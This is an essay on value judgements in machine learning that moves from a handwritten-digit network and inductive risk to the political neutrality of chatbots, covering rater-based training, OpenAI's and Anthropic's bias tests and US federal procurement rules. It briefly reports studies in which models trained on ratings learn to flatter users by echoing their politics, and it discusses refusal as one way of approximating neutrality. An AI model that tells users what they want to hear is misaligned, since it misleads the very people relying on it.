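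These are factual assumptions, and they could have been false. Suppose someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, so that the top left pixel always ended up near the middle, for example. The shuffled images would contain the same information, but neighbouring pixels would no longer belong to the same stroke, and the local detectors would lose their advantage. The designers had an epistemic reason for choosing local detectors, since they expected real digits to have local structure.

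The designers made other choices for a different kind of reason. They trained the network to reduce the squared error of its ten output units, with a target of +1 for the correct digit's unit and −1 for the other nine, because this measure changes smoothly. Gradient descent can't use the more obvious measure, the number of digits the network gets wrong. A tiny change in one adjustable number usually leaves every classification the same, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust that number.

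Squared error can also rank networks differently from the count of mistakes. Suppose that for a handwritten seven, one network gives 0.3 for "seven" and −0.2 for every other digit. It reads the digit correctly, and its squared error is 0.7² + (9 × 0.8²) = 6.25. Another network gives 0.8 for "seven", 0.9 for "one" and −1 for the rest. It reads the seven as a one, but its squared error is 0.2² + 1.9² = 3.65. An engineer who cared only about correct readings would have no reason to prefer the second result on this digit. The designers accepted such cases because they needed a measure that a computer could minimise.

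| Choice | What the designers did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Local features | Connected each first-layer unit to a 5 by 5 patch | Epistemic: local parts identify a shape |
| Shared numbers | Used the same detector all over the image | Epistemic: a feature can appear anywhere |
| Tolerance of small shifts | Averaged neighbouring results | Epistemic: a shifted digit is the same digit |
| Loss function | Minimised squared error | Practical: gradient descent can't minimise a count of mistakes |
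| Starting weights | Drew them at random from a range that suited the units | Partly epistemic, but other starting points might have done as well |

### What Sterkenburg disputes and what he concedes

Sterkenburg uses the network to argue that Johnson moves too quickly from underdetermination to values. Johnson's argument against a clean division assumes that designers' particular social and political setting affects the canons they choose. This assumption fits a trial of a sleeping drug fairly well, but it fits empirical risk minimisation less well, because theorists developed the rule and its guarantees as a general account of accurate prediction. An engineer at a post office can use the rule for the theorists' reasons, regardless of the post office's politics.

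He says the same of Bayes's rule, which Johnson includes among her canons. One of several general arguments philosophers have offered for the Bayesian approach concerns bets. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain should be willing to pay 60p for each of two tickets, one paying £1 if it rains and the other £1 if it doesn't. They would spend £1.20 and get back £1 either way. Probabilities that add up to one avoid this sure loss, and it is hard to find anything political in this argument.

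Sterkenburg accepts that such arguments have practical elements. Losing money is a practical harm, and philosophers who replace bets with a measure of accuracy have to choose the measure. Learning theorists assume that examples are independent draws from one source, partly because this makes the mathematics easier. He also accepts that nobody could have designed the digit network using epistemic reasons alone, since ease of computation influenced the loss function and the starting weights. He calls choices like these, which the evidence leaves open, "epistemically unforced", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Wendy Parker. So he agrees with Johnson that non-epistemic judgements enter every real learning algorithm, but he doesn't think this follows from underdetermination.

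It is less clear whether ease of computation is a "value" in Johnson's sense, and Sterkenburg leaves the question open. Johnson has ethical and social values in mind. Training the improved network took about three days on a workstation of the time, and wanting to finish in three days instead of thirty is not a moral or political position. Choosing a faster training method could still have moral effects. If the method did worse on rare styles of handwriting, letters from people who write that way would be misdelivered more often. The objection would then be to that effect, and a critic would have to show that it occurs.

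Sterkenburg's most important concession is his suggestion that decisions throughout the pipeline, from choosing a problem to accepting a trained model, probably interact in complicated ways. If so, social and ethical considerations about a program's use may well affect the design of its learning algorithm too. The boundary he draws between stating a problem and solving it is hard to maintain even for the digit network. Counting mistakes is part of stating the problem, but squared error replaced that count because of the method used to solve it.

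This concession matters for Johnson's question about the superhuman engineer. Even if all the engineer's assumptions about images were epistemic, someone would still have to say what the program is for and which mistakes to avoid. The post office wanted mail delivered, and the envelopes from Buffalo were good examples only if the people who addressed them wrote like the people whose mail the machine would sort. Neither the purpose nor the choice of examples makes the network politically partial, so the digit reader is a counterexample to the idea that a value-laden system must take a political side.

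### How sure is sure enough

Inductive risk is a separate reason that values enter into inference, and it doesn't depend on how a learner chooses among hypotheses. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that since no evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Johnson adapts Rudner's example of a buckle factory. The engineers should demand more evidence that the buckles are sound if they are for seat belts than if they are for trousers.

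The size of the difference is easy to work out. Suppose a patient has cancer with probability p, and a doctor must decide whether to order a scan. Let A be the cost of a false alarm, a scan for someone who is well, and let M be the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of ordering the scan is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of not ordering it is p × M. The scan is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)A, which rearranges to

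p > A / (A + M).

The threshold is 1/2 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1/100 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10,000 patients each have a 3% chance of cancer, scanning them all produces about 9,700 false alarms, or 9,700 units of harm. Scanning none produces about 300 misses, or 300 × 99 = 29,700 units. A doctor who treated the two mistakes as equally bad would send nobody for a scan, on the same evidence.

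The calculation takes p as given. Even if a learner had a perfect inductive bias and always reported the true chance of cancer, the doctor would still have to decide where to put the threshold. If no action depends on a learner's predictions, as with a program that predicts the colours of emeralds for no practical purpose, the learner may still need an inductive bias, but there is no threshold to set and no inductive risk worth worrying about.

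The cost of an error also depends on whose losses are counted. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, uses the example of a bank that trains a program to sort loan applicants. The bank loses money if it lends to someone who defaults, and it loses business if it refuses someone who would have repaid. Suppose a default costs the bank £10,000 and a good customer brings in £500. The bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 500/10,500, or about 5%. If an unjustified refusal also costs the customer £2,000 and the bank counts that loss, the threshold rises to 2,500/12,500, or 20%. Data on past loans can help to estimate these sums, but they can't determine whether the bank ought to count the customer's loss.

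Karaca argues that such judgements enter while engineers are building a model, before anyone decides whether to accept it. Training can penalise one kind of mistake more heavily than another, and different ratios of penalties produce different models from the same records. Engineers can also leave the penalties equal, which Karaca describes as simply aiming for the highest accuracy. Sterkenburg answers that evidence doesn't force that choice either. This seems right, since by the formula above equal penalties amount to a threshold of 50%, which would be a terrible choice for a cancer test.

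### Reporting probabilities instead

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that a scientist's job is to report how probable a hypothesis is, not to accept it, and that the decision should be left to whoever has to act. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, a doctor may refuse to give the vaccine to a child while a vet gives it to a monkey. A scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would fail one of them, but both can use the same probability.

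Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of one in a thousand has accepted the hypothesis that one in a thousand is the right degree of confidence, and that this hypothesis could also be mistaken. Jeffrey's defenders deny that having a degree of confidence is the same as accepting anything.

The philosophers Heather Douglas and Daniel Steel give a stronger answer. They argue that to arrive at probabilities, scientists have to accept some data as sound, some background theories as true and some statistical model as good enough, and that each of these decisions can go wrong in ways that hurt people. Eric Winsberg has argued this in detail for climate models, though Parker thinks he exaggerates how much social values influence the resulting estimates. Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey himself saw "great difficulties" in the view that scientists should only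 report probabilities.

Johnson considers whether computers could do better than people here, since a program might come closer to an ideal Bayesian reasoner than any scientist does. She doesn't settle this, but replies that it would exempt very few programs, because most of them classify and decide. Some, such as COMPAS, only give a score, but she cites evidence that these scores sway judges' rulings.

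Jeffrey's proposal works only up to a point for the digit network. The network gives ten activity levels, one for each digit, which aren't probabilities but do indicate how clear the answer is. A separate rule can reject doubtful digits and send them to a human sorter. Le Cun and colleagues reported that the rule had to reject about 9% of handwritten digits to bring the error rate down to 1%. (They had tuned the rule on the test digits, so this was probably a little optimistic.) A post office could keep the same trained network and set a stricter rule for parcels of medicine than for advertisements. To that extent the engineers can leave the judgement to others, as Jeffrey wanted. Yet someone still has to choose the 1%, and if the machine sorts the mail with no human check, that choice has to be built into it before it starts work.

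Values affect such thresholds, which raises the question of which influences are legitimate. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, a preprint that calls the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning, surveys several answers. Douglas's answer is that values may help determine how much evidence is enough but may not directly decide whether to accept a claim. By her standard, a hospital can order a scan for a patient with a 3% chance of cancer because a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, but it can't cite that as a reason to write in the patient's notes that she probably has cancer.

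## Whether language models can be politically neutral, 2022 to 2026

Step 4 of the argument, that no AI is morally or politically neutral, is most plausible for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train these models on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then adjust them to respond to people's requests. Unlike a digit reader, which only has to tell a seven from a one, a chatbot gets questions about abortion, taxes and immigration, and people disagree about what a good answer would be.

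### Reasons for calling neutrality impossible

Jillian Fisher and colleagues defended a version of step 4 for these models in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, which appeared in March 2025. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that every political topic forces one to take some kind of position and that inaction helps the stronger side. They also point out that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. They argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are political positions too. They doubt that anyone could verify neutrality by an action's consequences, which are uncertain, or by the intention behind it, since we can't read the decision-maker's mind.

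These arguments work against absolute neutrality, but most people who want a neutral chatbot want something narrower, such as equal treatment of two parties, which doesn't require neutrality about tolerance. The point about moderates counts only against the view that a neutral system should hold middling opinions. A librarian can shelve both candidates' memoirs side by side without adopting a view halfway between them.

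The argument about inaction depends on what inaction is compared with. Suppose a candidate leads by 55% to 45% and a chatbot refuses to discuss the election. The leader is better off than if the chatbot had persuaded some voters to support the other candidate, but no better off than if the chatbot didn't exist. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

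They give a further technical reason besides the risk of skewed data and human feedback: models choose words partly at random. A model could therefore be neutral on average and still lean one way in a particular reply. For example, a model that endorsed each of two candidates half the time would have no statistical bias towards either, but every user who asked would get a partisan reply.

Neither of these technical reasons comes from learning theory. Engineers can also remove most of the randomness by making a model always choose the most probable word. Fisher and colleagues don't use the no-free-lunch theorems or the need for inductive bias, so their claim that neutrality is impossible rests almost entirely on political philosophy.

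They also cite Yann LeCun for the view that neutrality is technically impossible, and date his remark to September 2022. The date must be wrong, because in the recording they cite he discusses Gemini 1.5, which Google announced in February 2024. He also gave a different reason. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he answers "absolutely not" when asked whether an unbiased AI system is possible. He says this is "not because of technological challenges", although those exist, but because "bias is in the eye of the beholder".

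Disagreement about whether a system is biased doesn't establish that no system can be unbiased. Two drivers can disagree about whether a speed camera is accurate, and one of them can be right. Later in the conversation LeCun made the weaker claim that no system will be *perceived* as unbiased by everyone, which is much easier to accept. If people have agreed on a standard of even treatment, whether a model meets it is a factual question. But they may never agree on a standard, and measuring the model can't resolve that disagreement.

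### Where a model's political behaviour comes from

A model's training text includes speeches and articles from many political camps, so a model that has only learned to predict text can continue a socialist pamphlet or a conservative sermon. Even a perfectly representative collection of text would not determine which of these perspectives the model should answer from when a user asks if taxes are too high.

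Engineers narrow this down with human feedback. In one method, as LeCun describes it, people rate several answers to the same question, and engineers train a smaller network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. In another method, people write good answers for the model to imitate.

The company has to choose the raters and decide what to tell them. Suppose a rater compares two answers about gun control, one that gives each side's best arguments and one that reports what most studies have found. The first answer wins if the company tells raters to reward balance, and the second wins if it tells them to reward agreement with the evidence. If the company gives no instruction on this, the result depends on who is rating.

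The strength of the training matters too. In a common form of it, the odds between two possible answers change, ideally, according to the formula

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β),

where d is the difference between their predicted ratings and β is a number that engineers choose. A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Suppose answer A leans towards one party, answer B leans towards the other, and 60% of raters prefer A. The usual reward model then gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, the model will give A 60% of the time when β is 1, but about 98% of the time when β is 0.1. The ratings are the same in both cases. The engineers' setting determines whether a modest majority among the raters becomes near-unanimity in the model.

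Ratings can also reward models for agreeing with users. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. A model trained to please may therefore lean left with one user and right with another.

Companies then add written rules. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described its rules in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Some are in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Others are character traits, and since early 2024 Anthropic has trained the model by rewarding responses that fit them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Anthropic chose these traits and could not have inferred from any body of text that a chatbot ought to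 have them. It lets businesses that build products on Claude choose differently.

Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, suggested that the left-wing leanings of technology workers show up in their products. LeCun disagreed. He thinks companies mainly try not to offend their customers, and that correcting for one bias can easily go too far, as when Google's system produced pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. He was speaking from experience and offered no data, but an advantage of his explanation is that it doesn't assume engineers are pushing their own politics.

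Inductive bias affects this process because raters see only a tiny share of the questions users will ask. Suppose they have rewarded balanced answers about taxes, guns and abortion, and then a user asks about a local dispute over a cycle lane. "Give both sides whenever people disagree about politics" and "give both sides on taxes, guns and abortion" fit the training examples equally well, so the network's inductive bias affects which it follows. But the network has an inductive bias whether or not it extends the balance to cycle lanes.

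### Neutrality by degrees

Despite their title, Fisher and colleagues want developers to pursue neutrality. They follow the political philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality can be a matter of degree, as Nagel thought objectivity was. They propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, others to a model's overall behaviour, and one to all the models on the market.

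| Method | What it involves | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | People may not learn, for example, what their rights are |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | The choice of fact can hint at an answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable view | Someone decides which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The answer may still sway people |
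| Uniform neutrality | Giving everyone the same answer | The answer ignores what a user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own leaning | Users hear less from the other side |
| System transparency | Publishing a model's known slants | The slants remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different slants | Contradictory answers may confuse people |

Some of these methods are incompatible. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), which means that the model's answer to question x is about the same whether it has information K or L about the user. Reflective neutrality requires the answer to change with the user's politics. A model can't do both, so a promise of "neutrality" is ambiguous unless the developer says which kind they mean.

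LeCun favours a diversity of AI models, which he compares to newspapers. He wants companies to release models openly so that any group can adapt one to its own language and values. Fisher and colleagues express this idea as a requirement that the variance of the models' answers exceed some threshold. But answers can vary widely without being politically balanced. On a scale from −1 for far left to +1 for far right, nine models at −0.5 and one at +1 have a variance of about 0.2. Five models at −0.45 and five at +0.45 have the same variance, but only this second group has as many models on the right as on the left.

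Fisher and colleagues also tested which methods existing models used. On 150 questions of political opinion, each asked in 20 formats, GPT-4o presented a range of views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement, so small differences between models are unreliable.

Another part of the test used 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers wanted models to answer directly, without presenting several views. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of cases. This counted against it, though it would have been right for a question about taxes. Fisher and colleagues call their choice of desired answers subjective. Most readers would probably make the same choice about human rights, but someone still has to decide which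 questions are open to debate before the test can begin.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measured slant

In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a test of its own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which run from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. One of OpenAI's models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looked for five faults:

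- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The worst-case scores of two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. The newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate good behaviour scored above zero. Charged liberal questions biased the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. The difference could come from the models or from the liberal questions being more provocative, since the published account gives no separate measure of how charged each question was.

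OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real-world responses show signs of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were about politics, for example, 0.01% of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones.

Anthropic published a different test the following month. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair were for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as arguments for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. A model loses marks for even-handedness if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

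| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The last column matters because Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change the results, and Claude's prompt included instructions about political balance. Different set-ups may therefore explain part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5. Llama's much lower score is harder to explain this way. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish good results. Fortune (2025) noted that the test appeared while the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against "woke AI".

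Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against others. It agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the grading was consistent but weaker evidence that it was right, because graders with the same instructions can make the same mistake.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. For example, if supporters of two parties each asked for a speech, a model might write a rousing one for the first and give the second a polite summary of the issue, though each answer might look harmless alone.

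Both tests were made by companies that sell the models they tested, and both concentrate on American politics. A study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, asked the public instead. It found that users overwhelmingly perceive left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt led many of the models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Perceived slant isn't the same as slant by a stated standard, because users may dislike an accurate answer. But the study does count against a fatalistic reading of LeCun's remark, since some answers look fair to more people than others do, even if none will look fair to everybody.

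### One question under three standards

Suppose a user asks whether their city should cap rents. Of ten good but hypothetical studies, eight found that caps reduce the number of homes to let, and two found no effect. One developer wants to give each side equal space, so its model writes 150 words in favour of the cap and 150 against. A second developer wants answers to match the expert evidence, so its model writes 240 words about the harm to supply and 60 about the studies that found none. A third doesn't want to influence voters at all, so its model declines to answer.

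| Answer | Judged by equal space | Judged by the evidence | Judged by influence on voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words for each side | Even | Slanted towards supporters of the cap | Slanted if one side's case is more persuasive |
| 240 words against, 60 in favour | Slanted towards opponents | Even | Probably slanted towards opponents |
| Refusal | Even, at no words each | Slanted towards supporters, whose opponents lose their best evidence | Even |

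Each answer is even-handed by its developer's standard but can look slanted by another. The equal-space answer gives half its length to a finding that a fifth of the studies support. A supporter of the cap could complain that the evidence-based answer gives four times as much space to the other side. The refusal treats the two sides identically, but OpenAI's test would count it as a fault unless the model had a valid reason to refuse.

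Anthropic's test also includes requests to argue for one side. A good persuasive essay for a rent cap will be one-sided, so the test checks whether the model would write an equally good essay against the cap. Even though the supply figures are true, the second developer's model might fail if it had learned to put them in every answer.

The three standards don't always conflict. A model that misreported the studies, argued only for the cap and refused to help its opponents would give unequal space, depart from the evidence and probably sway voters. It would be less neutral than the first two answers by the standards of equal space and evidence, and less neutral than the refusal by all three. We can often say that one system is less neutral than another without ranking all systems on a single scale, and this is enough to make sense of Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees.

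Better studies could settle how a rent cap affects the supply of homes. But suppose everyone agreed that the cap would save each current tenant £100 a month and leave 500 fewer homes for newcomers. People could still disagree about whether to adopt it, because some care more about keeping existing neighbours in place and others about letting new people in. An answer that matches the evidence can include both effects, but the evidence doesn't determine how to weigh them.

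### American federal rules

The United States government has tried to make neutrality a condition of selling it language models. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids them from manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

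The order describes one model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. Both are real failures, because the pictures were inaccurate and the refusal would fail a paired test like Anthropic's.

However, the only dogma the order names is DEI, which the president's opponents are more likely to support. The order's description of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study both concepts, and some questions about them are factual. A model that accurately reported evidence of discrimination could satisfy the first principle, but a cautious contractor might still worry that it violated the second and put a government contract at risk. The rent example involved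 the same conflict between following the evidence and giving each side equal space.

The order is less strict than its title suggests. It forbids developers to encode partisan judgments *intentionally*, so a slant that entered unintentionally through the raters wouldn't obviously violate that rule. It also allows judgments that the user has asked for or can readily see. Vendors can comply by disclosing their system prompts or evaluations, which is close to the system transparency that Fisher and colleagues recommend.

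Russell Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, issued the guidance for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a summary of how the model was trained, and for a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. The guidance gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test but doesn't set a pass mark. It exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

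The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then had to turn the principles into contract language. Its first draft appeared in March 2026. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's commentary *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the draft named DEI as a dogma and let the government suspend a system until the vendor had fixed any problems. A contractor that lost its contract for breaking the principles might also have to pay for the system's removal.

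A revised draft in June kept the "unbiased AI principles". EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups called them technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse, warning that an administration could press developers to change their models to suit its own objectives. K. Sophie Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others also had major objections, and that the principles were among the disputed parts.

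The GSA issued its final clause on 28 September 2026. It replaces the principles with a single requirement that contractors use reasonable efforts to make their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). It no longer bans embedding partisan or ideological judgments, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is to follow (MeriTalk, *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*).

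The executive order still binds agencies, so the neutrality requirement remains. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, who thinks the changes show how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias, but said "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. That worry seems justified, because a contractor can prepare for a test with published questions and a pass mark but can't predict what an official will find ideological.

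### What the theorems can say about slant

None of the GSA's difficulties came from a no-free-lunch theorem, and the theorems couldn't have helped it either. Suppose a model faces ten new political questions, each with one answer favoured by party A and one by party B, and assume for now that one of the two is correct. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of correct answers. If these are weighted equally, a model will be right on five questions on average whether it always gives party A's answer, always gives party B's, or gives each party's answer five times.

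The theorem therefore gives the partisan models and the balanced one the same score. Swapping the names of the parties leaves it unchanged, so it cannot show that models must favour the left, the right or anyone else. The version that needs no weighting doesn't help either, because it shows only that each model would do badly in some situation where another would do well. To find out which of the three models is slanted, someone has to look at their answers, which takes only a minute.

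Many political questions may have no correct answer of the kind these calculations assume. Philosophers disagree about whether a claim such as "a city should put its current tenants before newcomers" can be true. Even if it can, developers have no agreed way to check whether it is. They then have no target function against which to count errors, so the theorems, which are about errors, don't apply.

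Engineers can still train a model on such questions, but they have to use the approval of a particular group of raters, under particular instructions, in place of the truth. A model could predict that approval perfectly and share all the raters' political leanings, and more ratings from the same people would only make it match them more closely. But on a factual question, new evidence, such as a new study of rent caps, can expose a mistake that all the raters shared. Values therefore have a larger role when a question has no agreed answer, and Fisher and colleagues are right that the developer can't avoid value judgments by appealing to the data. This supports a limited form of step 4, but it has nothing to do with a learner's need for inductive bias, since it would be equally true of a company that wrote every answer by hand.

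A critic can go further and argue that tests of neutrality contain a hidden standpoint, and this is partly right. OpenAI took topics from the platforms of the major American parties, and Anthropic's pairs mainly reflect current American debate. A view that both parties reject, such as abolishing the army, might never come up in either test, so a model could respond to it with scorn and still score very well. The tests measure only how evenly a model treats the positions their designers thought worth including. Haraway would probably recognise the problem, especially if a company advertised its model as simply "unbiased".

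The measurements are still useful despite the critic's point. By Anthropic's standard, Llama 4 scored 66% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, and a Republican or Democrat who receives a worse essay than a neighbour from the other party has a reasonable complaint, whatever the test left out. The complaint depends on a norm, as in Kelly's account of bias, but this norm is easy to state. Anthropic also published its prompts and grader instructions, so a pacifist who thinks the test ignores their views can write the missing prompt pairs and run it again. A contractor whose model the government suspends for "unsolicited ideological content" could not run a similar test unless the government first said what it counts as ideological.
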